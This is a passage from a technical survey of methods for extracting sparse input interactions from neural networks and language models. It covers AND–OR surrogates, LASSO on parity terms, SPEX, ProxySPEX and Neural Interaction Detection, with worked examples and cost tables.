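The L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values, including |d|) is 10.5 at d = 0, where the list contains only AND effects. It falls to 7.5 at d = −1.5 and stays there until d = −2.5. At d = −1.5, the surrogate subtracts 1.5 if either word is present, subtracts a further 1 for "fails" and adds 5 when both words are present. This split has a smaller L1 norm than the AND list, but both have three effects. At d = −2, the norm is also 7.5, but there are four effects. A smaller L1 norm therefore doesn't guarantee a shorter list, although the two usually go together.

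### Letting small errors go unexplained

An exact fit also has to reproduce tiny irregularities in the network's outputs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that these can greatly change the extracted interactions, especially those of high order. High-order interactions are more sensitive because an AND effect of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If each output can be off by δ, a single-word effect can be off by 2δ and a ten-word effect by 1,024δ. Random, independent errors partly cancel, but the typical error is still about 23 times larger for ten words than for one.

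Li and Zhang therefore replace v(T) with v(T) + ε(T), where ε(T) is a second adjustable number for each mask. The two parts become ½(v(T) + ε(T)) + γ(T) and ½(v(T) + ε(T)) − γ(T). The optimiser adjusts ε and γ together, keeping each ε(T) within a small bound, typically a few per cent or less of |v(N) − v(∅)|.

Suppose the output of "x₁ or x₂" is 1.02 instead of 1 when both variables are present. One exact explanation has an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 0.02. If the error term may be as large as 0.02, the surrogate can fit this output as 1 and drop the AND effect. But the objective does not distinguish noise from real effects, so the optimiser uses the error term wherever doing so lowers the objective. If it also raises the output at the blank mask from 0 to 0.02, the OR effect can shrink to 0.98 with every output still within the allowed error. The error term therefore shrinks real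 effects much as the penalty in an ordinary LASSO does.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues stated the method without γ. They minimise

Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)|, subject to |h(T) − v(T)| ≤ ε for every mask T,

where h is the surrogate and ε is now one fixed tolerance. This is the same problem in different variables. Given any surrogate within the tolerance, let the error term at each mask be h(T) − v(T). The surrogate then fits the adjusted outputs exactly, and taking its AND part as v_and gives the γ that produces it. Conversely, any allowed γ and error term give a surrogate within the tolerance.

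Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance in proportion to the gap between the full and blank outputs, averaged over many inputs, whereas Li and Zhang use the gap for the input being explained. With an averaged gap, an input whose output barely changes under masking gets a tolerance that is large relative to its own range of outputs. This alone may make its list of interactions short or even empty.

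Recent studies use the procedure to compare language models as well as to explain single outputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views* extracts interactions repeatedly during fine-tuning to track which ones training removes, preserves or adds. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the interactions in 50 language models change when the prompt's format changes but its meaning doesn't. Their stated objective includes γ but omits the error term.

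### Choosing the variables, the masks and the output

These choices come before any optimisation, and they differ between studies.

| Study and input | Variables | What replaces a masked variable | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, images | 10 of 25 blocks in an early layer | a fixed baseline vector | log odds of the true class |
| Ren and colleagues, images | 10 random patches | baseline values | log odds of the true class |
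| Zhang and colleagues, text | 10 hand-picked words or phrases | a baseline embedding | log odds of the next token |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, text | a sample of words from the prompt | a baseline embedding | log odds of the response's first token |
| Qin and colleagues, text | words in a question and its answer options | an unknown-word or padding token | log odds of the correct answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, point clouds | 9 labelled parts of a motorbike | the same points, moved to the cloud's centre | log odds of the true class |

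For images, Zhang and colleagues pick the ten blocks with the largest average activation, which makes the selection more likely to include something the network responds to. Ren and colleagues pick patches at random, which avoids favouring high-activation regions but may miss the object. With either method, a block can show different things in different images, so Zhang and colleagues switched to nine labelled parts, such as the nose, the mouth and the left eye, to look for interactions that recur across face images.

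Text divides more naturally, but models break it into tokens (words or pieces of words) in different ways. In Qin and colleagues' example, "Elements" is two tokens for Llama-2-7B and one for Qwen3-8B. They use whole words as variables so that an interaction refers to the same set of words in every model. They leave words that only format the question, such as "Answer:", in place as background.

No replacement for a masked variable is completely neutral. Qin and colleagues note that zero or average values can put black or grey patches into an image, which a network may process as content, and that blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes. For text, they replace the word with a special token and claim that this removes its meaning without introducing artefacts. The tokens they list give some reason to doubt this. They prefer a model's token for unknown words and otherwise use its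 padding token. In most of the Qwen models, the padding token also marks the end of a text, so masking a word in the middle of a question may act as a signal that the text ends there. Two sizes of Qwen3 instead use a token reserved for padding images. Differences between models, or between sizes of the same model, may therefore be partly due to the choice of token.

The choice of output can also create or remove interactions. Suppose a classifier gives even odds on a blank input, and each of two words multiplies the odds by 9. The probabilities are 0.5 for the blank input, 0.9 with either word and about 0.988 with both. The AND effect of the pair is 0.988 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.312 if the output is the probability, but zero if the output is the log odds, because each word adds the same amount to the log odds with or without the other. The interaction in the probabilities arises only because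 a probability cannot exceed 1. All the studies in the table use log odds, which have no upper limit.

A researcher also has to choose which score to explain. For an image that the network misclassifies, the log odds of the true class describe the evidence for an answer the network did not give. For language models, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues define the output as the sum of the log odds of every token in a target response, but their experiments use only the first token. The interactions then explain how the response begins and may reveal little about the rest.

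### The exponential cost and the fixed background

Each added variable doubles the number of masks, so thirteen variables need 8,192 runs of the network and twenty-five need more than 33 million. Qin and colleagues' example question, "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", has nine words and four one-word answer options. Using all thirteen words as variables with each of their five prompt formats takes 40,960 runs for one question and one model.

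Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report an average of 30 to 50 seconds to compute all the interactions for one input. If ten variables took 40 seconds, twenty would take more than eleven hours at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues describe 25 variables as computationally intractable. To get outputs for masks of a whole image, they merged its 25 blocks into 12 pairs and one unpaired block, which reduced the number of masks to 8,192.

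Usually, though, researchers keep the number of variables small by leaving the rest of the input unmasked. This changes the meaning of the interactions. Let B be the set of background variables, which are always present. For the AND expansion, the effect that the procedure reports for a set S is

Σ over R ⊆ B of I(S ∪ R),

where I is the AND effect in an analysis of the whole input. The reason is that, with B always present, any interaction between S and background variables appears and disappears together with S. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the effect of 6.5 for "never fails" is therefore the sum of 16 whole-sentence effects, one for each subset of the other four words. It includes any effect of "never fails to impress" as a unit. If a researcher picks ten words from a prompt of forty, each reported effect combines about a billion.

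An interaction's reported order can therefore be too low, because a pair on the list may be part of a larger group, most of which stayed in the background. Large effects with opposite signs can also cancel in the sum, making a set appear unimportant even though the network's response to it depends heavily on the surrounding words.

An OR effect, by contrast, becomes part of the constant and never appears on the list if its set contains even one background variable, because its OR condition is then always satisfied. For example, suppose either word in "boring and disappointing" is enough to make the review negative. If "disappointing" is in the background, masking "boring" changes nothing. The procedure therefore reports no effect for "boring" and no interaction between the two words, even though "boring" would have been enough by itself.

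Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that fewer than ten text segments are often enough, because language models usually attend to only a few when they make a prediction. A close match between surrogate and network over the 2ⁿ masks cannot confirm this, since the other words are the same in every mask. Masking all the selected words and leaving the other words visible is a more direct check. If the output stays close to its value on the full input, the other words are enough to produce most of it, and interactions among the selected words leave most of the prediction unexplained.

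Qin and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the number of variables on open-ended tasks: treating uninformative words as background and merging related words into phrases. Their main conclusions about which models are less sensitive to prompts stayed the same. These conclusions are based on averages over many inputs, so they could hold even if the lists for individual inputs changed a good deal. Merging also hides the individual effects of the words in a phrase and the interactions between them. If "never fails" were a single variable, the procedure would report one effect of 2.5 (the output of 3 with both words minus 0.5 with neither), and the list would no longer show that each word lowers the score when it appears without the other.

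## Sparse regression on parity terms, and scaling to long inputs

The AND–OR procedure needs the network's output on every mask, which limits it to about a dozen variables. A regression can work from a sample. The researcher draws m masks S₁, …, S_m at random, keeping each variable with probability ½, and runs the network on each. The surrogate is a sum of parity terms with at most d variables, and its coefficients b_T minimise

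Σᵢ (v(Sᵢ) − Σ over |T| ≤ d of (−1)^|Sᵢ∩T| b_T)² + λ Σ |b_T|.

The cap d assumes that the output depends mainly on small groups of variables. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists this "low-degreeness" and sparsity as the two properties that make long inputs tractable.

Masks drawn this way remove about half of the input. For a 300-word review, they keep about 150 words and practically never more than 200. The coefficients therefore describe how the network responds to text with about half its words missing, and the fit gives no extra weight to text that is nearly intact.

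### Orthogonality and the threshold

Because parity terms are orthogonal over all 2ⁿ masks, a LASSO fit to every mask soft-thresholds each Fourier coefficient separately. With the plain sum of squared errors above, the coefficient of T minimises 2ⁿ(F(T) − b_T)² + λ|b_T|. Dividing by 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives

½(b_T − F(T))² + (λ/2ⁿ⁺¹)|b_T|,

so the threshold is λ/2ⁿ⁺¹.

The same λ can therefore mean very different things in two papers. The table compares three common ways of writing the objective when the fit includes all masks.

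| Measure of misfit in the objective | Threshold | λ for a threshold of 0.05 when n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| half the average squared error | λ | 0.05 |
| half the summed squared error | λ/2ⁿ | 51.2 |
| the summed squared error | λ/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 102.4 |

Kang and colleagues use the plain sum of squared errors, while Butler and colleagues fit the LASSO with scikit-learn, which uses half the average. With a sample of m masks, m replaces 2ⁿ, so the threshold for the plain sum is roughly λ/(2m). Doubling the number of masks without changing λ therefore halves this threshold.

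Orthogonality also means that leaving out a term does not change the other coefficients. In the "never fails" example, the parity coefficients of the two words are −0.875 and −0.375 whether or not the surrogate has a term for the pair. The AND effects of the two words are −1.5 and −2.5 when the pair has its own term, but a least-squares fit with only single-word terms gives 1.75 and 0.75. Both signs change because the single-word terms take on part of the missing pair's effect.

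For the same reason, parity coefficients do not amplify output noise. The squared errors in all 2ⁿ coefficients sum to only the average squared noise per mask. AND effects can amplify noise, and Kang and colleagues report that this made an earlier algorithm, which searched directly for sparse AND effects, fail in practice.

The obvious way to estimate F(T) from m sampled masks is to average the output times the sign of its parity term. The parity terms are only approximately uncorrelated over a sample, so the other terms don't cancel exactly. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the resulting error is about 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 masks, even when the network is noiseless. An input of 100 words has 166,751 parity terms of up to three variables, and the largest error among them would be nearly 0.05 by chance.

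A researcher can tolerate this by raising the threshold on the averages. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) shows that, for s terms, this procedure keeps the surrogate's error below ε at every mask if the number of masks is proportional to ns²/ε². The LASSO can use fewer masks when the outputs have little noise, because it fits the terms jointly, and strong terms already in the surrogate no longer distort the estimates of the rest. If the output is exactly a sum of k parity terms from a list of M candidates, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients finds them with high probability from a number of random masks proportional to k log M. *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2026) derives this from a general theorem on sparse recovery. No real network is exactly sparse, but the number of masks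 is not the main obstacle to a longer list, since going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the bound.

### Few parity terms or few AND terms

A function can be sparse in one vocabulary and dense in the other. Write xᵢ = 1 when variable i is present and 0 when it is masked, and let χᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ be its parity term. Then

x₁x₂x₃ = ⅛(1 − χ₁)(1 − χ₂)(1 − χ₃).

Multiplying out gives eight parity terms, including the constant, each of absolute size 1/8. In the other direction,

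χ₁χ₂χ₃ = (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃),

so a single three-way parity term becomes eight AND terms: a constant of 1, three single-variable effects of −2, three pair effects of 4 and a triple effect of −8. Their absolute sizes sum to 27. For d variables the number of terms is 2ᵈ in both directions, but the sums of absolute sizes are 1 and 3ᵈ.

Under the first conversion, an AND effect of size a on d words enters a parity LASSO as coefficients of size a/2ᵈ. If no other effects overlap with it, a threshold of 0.1 completely removes a five-word AND effect unless it is larger than 3.2, while a two-word effect only has to exceed 0.4 to survive.

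Parity coefficients are hard to read, so Kang and colleagues convert them into AND effects after the fit, with the formula

I(S) = (−2)^|S| × Σ over T ⊇ S of F(T).

For "never fails" this gives 4 × 1.625 = 6.5 for the pair, as it should. The conversion does not preserve sparsity. The L1 fit with a threshold of 0.5 kept "never" at −0.375 and the pair at 1.125, and set "fails" to zero. In AND form, the same surrogate has effects of −1.5 for "never", 4.5 for the pair and −2.25 for "fails", so the word that the penalty removed from the parity list has the second-largest effect by magnitude. A paper that reports a short list of parity terms has therefore not shown that a short list of ANDs exists.

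Kang and colleagues found that a LASSO on parity terms usually predicts the network's outputs better than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley, two established methods that regress on AND terms. They suspect that the properties of the Fourier transform are responsible, but the choice of terms alone cannot explain the difference. Parity terms up to order d can express exactly the same functions as AND terms up to order d, so with the same masks and no penalty both regressions would give the same surrogate. The difference must come from the penalty, which treats the two sets of terms differently, or from the masks, since Faith-Shapley gives some masks more weight than others.

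### The cost of listing every term

A LASSO solver needs one column of data for each candidate term. The number of parity terms with at most d of n variables grows like nᵈ. An input of 100 words has 5,051 terms of at most two words, 166,751 of at most three and about 79 million of at most five. With 20,000 masks as rows, a table of those 79 million columns has about 1.6 trillion entries.

Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and colleagues met this limit in *Sparse Polynomial Learning and Graph Sketching* (2014), well before anyone applied the method to language models. Solving the L1 problem over all 2ⁿ parity terms needs close to the smallest possible number of samples, but its running time is exponential in n. They therefore shorten the list of terms before running the L1 step. They collect the random inputs at which the function takes its largest observed value and keep only the parity terms that have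 the same sign at all of them. If only one combination of signs produces the maximum, every true term passes this test, and at most 2ˢ⁺¹ candidates remain for a function with s terms. Their method is of little direct use for explaining a network, since 2ˢ⁺¹ is already over two million for s = 20.

Computation in the L1 approach grows at least in proportion to the length of the list of candidate terms, but other algorithms don't need the list. According to *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020), algorithms that group coefficients by hashing can find k parity terms of order at most d with a number of queries proportional to kd log n. These algorithms rely on choosing their own masks, which a researcher with a frozen network can do.

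### SPEX: coded masks instead of a list

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, adapts this idea to language models. Like the LASSO, it searches for a surrogate that is a sum of a few parity terms, but it does so without an L1 penalty.

With three variables and only four masks (nothing kept, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2}), the parity term for {1} has the signs +, −, +, −, and so does the term for {2,3}. No calculation on the four outputs can separate their coefficients. The eight parity terms fall into four such pairs, and a Fourier transform of the four outputs returns the sum of the two coefficients in each pair, an effect known in signal processing as aliasing.

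Suppose the output is 5 times the parity term for {2,3}. The four outputs give a value of 5 for the pair {1} and {2,3}, but don't show which of the two it belongs to. Running the network again with variable 2 switched in every mask, from kept to masked or the reverse, changes the sign of every parity term that contains variable 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The value becomes −5, so it must belong to {2,3}. This second set of masks is a shift of the first.

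SPEX does the same on a larger scale.

1. Draw b random sets of variables, with b = 8 in most of the experiments, and form all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of them. A variable is switched on in a combination if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen sets.
2. Run the network on these masks and on several dozen shifted copies.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each group of 256 outputs. With 100 words, each of the 256 resulting values, or bins, is a sum of 2⁹² coefficients.
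4. For each bin, read off from the changes of sign which term dominates it.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with two more random groupings, and compare.

Step 4 works only if a single large coefficient dominates the bin. If the network has 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in any one grouping, and only about a 3% chance of sharing a bin in all three. When SPEX identifies a term in one grouping, it subtracts that term from the matching bins in the other two. A bin that held two large terms now holds one, which SPEX can identify and subtract in turn. SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until no bin yields a new term.

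Switching one variable at a time would identify any term but take n shifts. Kang and colleagues instead switch groups of variables chosen according to a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so the number of shifts grows only with the logarithm of n. A standard decoder recovers the term from the pattern of signs as long as the number of variables in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, which they set to 5. It can therefore recover a three-variable term despite two wrong signs, but a five-variable term only if every sign is correct. When measured values near zero leave some signs in doubt, SPEX also tries the most likely alternatives, which can recover a term beyond this limit.

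Kang and colleagues used SPEX on GPT-4o mini, which usually answered a simplified trolley problem wrongly. The problem has 47 words, and one of the strongest interactions SPEX found was between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". To find this term, LASSO would have needed a list of 195,709 candidates.

If the number of bins grows in proportion to the number of terms s, the computation after the queries grows like sdn log n instead of nᵈ. This operation count doesn't guarantee success. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to later work, and report that the 2014 algorithm they started from failed on every problem they tried. SPEX can also fail if the coefficients are not sparse, because the bins then contain many terms of similar size. Although SPEX can in principle work on any model, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* reported in 2026 that it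 had been tested on only a handful of datasets.

### ProxySPEX: a fitted model instead of most of the queries

SPEX removes the long list but still needs tens of thousands of runs. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by assuming that the coefficients have structure beyond sparsity. They took 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until its surrogates were accurate. For each large parity coefficient, they calculated the percentage of the sets formed by removing one variable that also had a large coefficient, which averaged above 80%. They call coefficients with this pattern hierarchical.

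Part of this hierarchy may come from the choice of parity terms. A network that computed only x₁x₂x₃ would score 100%, because in parity form every subset of the three variables has a coefficient of the same size. In AND form, the same network would have one effect and no hierarchy. The finding supports using ProxySPEX on parity coefficients but is weak evidence that large AND effects come with large effects for their subsets.

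ProxySPEX has four steps.

1. Run the network on random masks. No code is needed.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the output from the mask. Each tree asks a series of questions such as "is this word present?", and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.
3. Compute the parity coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Optionally, refit those coefficients to the network's outputs, if this improves the prediction of held-out masks.

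Step 3 is exact for the trees. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) uses the same property of trees to compute Shapley values. The calculation of the coefficients starts at the leaves and works towards the root. Where the tree splits on variable i, each set of variables has one coefficient from each branch. Half the sum of the two goes to the coefficient for that set, and half their difference goes to the coefficient for the set with i added.

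A tree that reproduces the table of outputs for "never fails" can split on "never" first. In the branch without "never", the outputs are 0.5 and −2, which give a constant of −0.75 and a coefficient of 1.25 for "fails". In the branch with "never", the outputs are −1 and 3, which give a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −2. Averaging the two branches gives the constant at the root, (−0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.125, and the coefficient for "fails", (1.25 − 2)/2 = −0.375. Subtracting the second branch from the first and halving gives the coefficient for "never", (−0.75 − 1)/2 = −0.875, and the coefficient for the pair, (1.25 + 2)/2 = 1.625. These are the four Fourier coefficients of the original table.

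This search ranks and cuts terms instead of applying an L1 penalty, so the surviving coefficients do not shrink. However, Butler and colleagues include an L1 strength among the settings of both SPEX and ProxySPEX, and tune it over 100 values. This suggests that the final refit is a small LASSO on terms that another method has already selected.

Trees find an interaction one variable at a time, so they are unreliable without a hierarchy. If the output is a pure five-way parity, its average is the same whether any one of the five variables is present or not. A first split on any of them therefore does not improve the prediction, and the tree has no basis for choosing it. Butler and colleagues found that trees performed poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-way parity terms. They also warn that the extracted interactions may misrepresent the network whenever the trees predict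 its output badly.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) argue that the extraction step loses accuracy because it has to drop some of the parity coefficients. A tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ of them, about a thousand at depth 5 and a million at depth 10. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes each interaction directly from the trees in time proportional to their size. It can also estimate the interactions in the part of the output that the trees don't capture and add them back, which they recommend mainly for fewer than 30 variables. On 54 datasets they report lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. However, ProxySHAP estimates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which are weighted sums of AND effects over all sets that contain a given group. Precise estimates of these sums do not by themselves give a short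 list of interactions.

### Queries, running times and the direct LASSO

The table compares the length of the LASSO's list with the number of masks that SPEX and ProxySPEX use. The SPEX counts are for b = 8. The ProxySPEX counts follow Butler and colleagues' rule of α·n·log₂(n) masks, with α between 2 and 8.

| Variables | Terms up to order 3 | Terms up to order 5 | SPEX masks | ProxySPEX masks |
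|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,351 | 21,700 | 21,504 | 173–691 |
| 100 | 166,751 | 79 million | 31,488 | 1,329–5,315 |
| 1,000 | 167 million | 8.3 trillion | 43,008 | 19,932–79,726 |

SPEX is a poor choice for very short inputs. With 14 or fewer variables, it nominally needs more masks than exist. Its advantage appears as inputs grow. Kang and colleagues ran it on movie reviews of up to about 2,000 words and found that its running time did not increase with length, while the running times of methods that list every term rose steeply. A smaller b requires fewer queries but lowers accuracy somewhat. With b = 4, a 1,000-word input needs 2,688 masks.

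Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX with about a tenth of the queries on reviews of 256 to 512 words and image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 variables. The number of masks given by the rule grows faster than SPEX's count, so the table is not evidence that the same reduction would hold at 1,000 words. ProxySPEX was about 3 times faster overall with DistilBERT, a small language model, and about 5 times faster with CLIP, a larger model that matches images to text. These speedups are smaller than the reduction in queries because fitting trees takes longer than decoding.

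Queries take up most of the running time when each one is slow. In one experiment, Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B as the variables and measured the model's accuracy on 120 exam questions with some heads switched off. Evaluating each mask (a choice of which heads to switch off) took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, so 5,000 masks took about two and a half hours. At that rate, the 31,488 masks of SPEX would take about 15 hours.

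Random masks also let researchers reuse old runs. In another experiment, the variables were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and each query required training a new network on a subset of them. Butler and colleagues fitted ProxySPEX to the results of 300,000 such trainings from earlier work. SPEX could not have used these results because it requires its own coded masks, and a LASSO would have needed 1.25 billion columns just to include every pair of images.

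Kang and colleagues recommend solving the LASSO on parity terms directly when the input length n is "not too large" and the important interactions have low order. They give no cut-off, but suggest that a more refined version of SPEX would use n and d to choose between the two methods. Their code includes approximate message passing, an iterative solver that can be much faster than coordinate descent on this problem.

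Their experiments suggest where listing every term became difficult, although the regressions used AND terms. They included terms up to order 4 for at most 15 variables, order 3 for at most 31 and order 2 for at most 63. Each list had fewer than 5,000 terms, which is small for a LASSO, so the limits probably had more to do with the particular implementations than with the size of the regression. For 100 words, a list of terms up to order 3 has 166,751 terms. That is still fewer than in the largest problem that Chen, Donoho and Saunders solved in 2001, but with a sample of 10,000 masks the regression matrix would have 1.7 billion entries.

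## Finding interactions in the network's own weights

Masking methods use only a network's outputs, so every extra variable means more runs or a longer list of candidate terms. A researcher who has the network's weights can instead search them for places where inputs combine. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) introduced a method for this, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. They wanted to find out which variables interact in a dataset, so they trained a network on the data and looked for interactions in its weights. Unlike a LASSO on interaction terms, NID did not require them to list the terms or choose the form of each one, usually a product.

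NID uses the statistical definition of interaction. Under this definition, whether variables interact depends on the function over its whole range, whereas an AND effect is defined for one input and one baseline.

### Why interacting inputs share a hidden unit

In a feedforward network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. Tsang and colleagues use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.

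Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ interact but no hidden unit depends on all three. Then every unit in the last hidden layer leaves out at least one of them. We can put the units that leave out x₁ in one group, the remaining units that leave out x₂ in a second, and the rest, which must leave out x₃, in a third. The output is a constant plus one contribution from each group, and each contribution leaves out one of the variables. By the statistical definition, such a sum has no interaction among the three variables, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number of variables.

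Inputs can share a hidden unit without interacting. The sum x₁ + x₂ equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), so two units that each combine the inputs can cancel each other's nonlinearity. Tsang and colleagues consider this exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. But a single unit can also be additive over all the data. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10) equals x₁ + x₂ + 10 because the sum is always positive.

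Most trained networks have few weights of exactly zero, so every input reaches every hidden unit and the argument can't be used to rule out any interactions. NID therefore also needs to measure how strongly inputs combine.

### From weights to a ranking

For each unit i in the first hidden layer, NID computes the strength of a set S as

ωᵢ(S) = zᵢ × (smallest |Wᵢⱼ| among the inputs j in S),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i. The factor zᵢ measures the unit's influence on the output. To compute it, multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, and add up the products over all paths. Because the slope of a ReLU is at most 1, a change of d in the unit's value can change the output by at most zᵢd.

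Using the smallest weight makes sense because a unit cannot combine two inputs if one of them has a weight of zero, but an ordinary average would still give that pair a positive strength. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average, and the minimum ranked more true interactions ahead of the first false one than any other. They also approximated ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂) by the closest quadratic function for inputs between −1 and 1. By their formula, the size of the x₁x₂ coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of |a| and |b|.

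Computing the strength of every set would still take exponential time, so NID considers only a few sets at each unit. It sorts the unit's incoming weights by size and takes the two inputs with the largest weights as the first candidate set, then the three inputs with the largest weights, and so on up to all inputs. When the same set is a candidate at several units, NID adds up its strengths. With 30 inputs and 140 first-layer units, this gives at most 4,060 candidates, out of more than a billion possible sets. A separate version of NID scores every pair at every unit.

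Take a network with three inputs and two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₃)
- y = h₁ − 1.5h₂

The network has only one hidden layer, so each unit's influence is the absolute value of its output weight, which is 1 for h₁ and 1.5 for h₂.

| Set | Strength at h₁ | Strength at h₂ | Sum over both units | Score in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 2.3 | 2 |
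| {2,3} | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| {1,3} | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.4 | not proposed |
| {1,2,3} | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two columns differ because h₁ proposes only {1,2} and {1,2,3}, while h₂ proposes only {2,3} and {1,2,3}.

Tsang and colleagues choose how many of the ranked interactions to keep by training a simpler model with one small network for each variable and one for each included interaction. They add interactions from the top of the ranking until this model predicts held-out data as well as the original network.

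### What an L1 penalty adds during training

Suppose an L1 penalty during training removes the two smallest weights in the example, 0.1 and 0.2. Then h₁ depends only on x₁ and x₂, and h₂ only on x₂ and x₃. Since x₁ and x₃ no longer share a unit, {1,3} and {1,2,3} cannot be interactions. Only the other two sets remain in the ranking, and they keep their scores of 2 and 1.5.

Masking this smaller network gives a different list, which also depends on the input. With a baseline of zero and the input (1, 1, 1), the sum inside h₁ is nonnegative under every mask, so h₁ is additive and the AND effect of {1,2} is 0. The AND effect of {2,3} is 1.5, because h₂ equals 1 when only x₂ is present and 0 under the other three masks of that pair. At (1, −1, 1), with the same baseline, the effect of {1,2} is −2 and the effect of {2,3} is 0. A high NID score therefore indicates that two variables may interact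 somewhere in the data. It has no sign, and it doesn't show whether they interact for a particular input.

An L1 penalty may not be essential for NID. Tsang and colleagues trained networks with six kinds of penalty, including L1, a squared penalty and several that act on whole groups of weights. The average accuracy of the pairwise scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 with both L1 and the squared penalty, and between 0.93 and 0.95 with the others. These differences are smaller than the reported variation between trials. A squared penalty doesn't set weights to zero, so the ranking seems to need unimportant weights only to be small. The comparison didn't include a network trained without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much any of the penalties helps.

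### Synthetic tests and spurious interactions

In 2017, Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten synthetic functions of ten variables. They used 30,000 data points for each function, a third of them for training. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of interacting variables scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't interact, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

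NID averaged 0.92. Additive Groves, which compares sets of regression trees with and without a given interaction, averaged 0.87 and took far longer to run. RuleFit, another tree-based method, averaged 0.76, and a classical analysis of variance averaged 0.72. The hierarchical lasso, an L1 regression on pairwise products, averaged 0.70, partly because the test functions include exponentials, logarithms and square roots, which products of two variables approximate poorly.

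In another test, NID did worse than an L1 regression that had the right terms. The true interactions were products of two to five variables out of 200. Shooter, an L1-penalised logistic regression on products, found at least 96% of them at every order, while NID found between 19% and 30%. Unlike Shooter, NID assumes that an interaction among three variables comes with interactions among all its pairs, and this dataset did not meet that assumption.

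Main effects, which depend on one variable at a time, can also cause NID to report false interactions. A network can pass two unrelated main effects through the same hidden unit, as in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10), and NID then gives the two variables a positive score. To prevent this, Tsang and colleagues added a small separate network for each variable, whose output went directly into the final sum. They applied the L1 penalty only to the main network, which made training more likely to put main effects in the small ones. The table gives the AUC for the three functions where this made the most difference.

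| Test function | Main network only | With single-variable networks |
|---|---|---|
| F₂ | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F₄ | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F₆ | 0.98 | 0.70 |

F₂ and F₄ contain main effects that the ordinary network mixed with other variables. The opposite error occurred on F₆, which contains a true three-way interaction, √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). When one of these variables is close to 1 or −1, a sum of three parabolas approximates the interaction well. The single-variable networks learned these parabolas, leaving little of the interaction in the main network for NID to find. The average was 0.92 both with and without the extra networks because the loss on F₆ offset the gains elsewhere.

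The higher-order ranking also tends to merge overlapping pairs. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which has only pairwise interactions, NID often reports a single interaction among all three variables. On a dataset with 16 measurements of each printed letter, where the task was to separate A–M from N–Z, it reported one interaction among all 16 measurements. Adding this interaction to the simpler model recovered the full network's accuracy, but knowing only that all the measurements interact is of little use as an explanation.

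### Penalties that change the network

NID can rank interactions in any trained feedforward network, but the L1 penalty that makes the weights easier to interpret has to be applied during training. With the penalty, training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so each value of λ produces a different network. When a LASSO surrogate is fitted to a frozen network, λ changes only the explanation. A researcher who retrains a model with an L1 penalty and extracts its interactions has explained the new model, and the original may combine its inputs differently even if both predict equally well.

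Penalising weights also doesn't directly limit the number of interactions. Consider two units with ten inputs, each 0 or 1:

- ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9) is 1 when all ten inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it has one AND effect.
- ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 0.5) has an AND effect of 0.5 or −0.5 for every one of the 1,023 non-empty sets.

The weights are identical, and only the bias differs.

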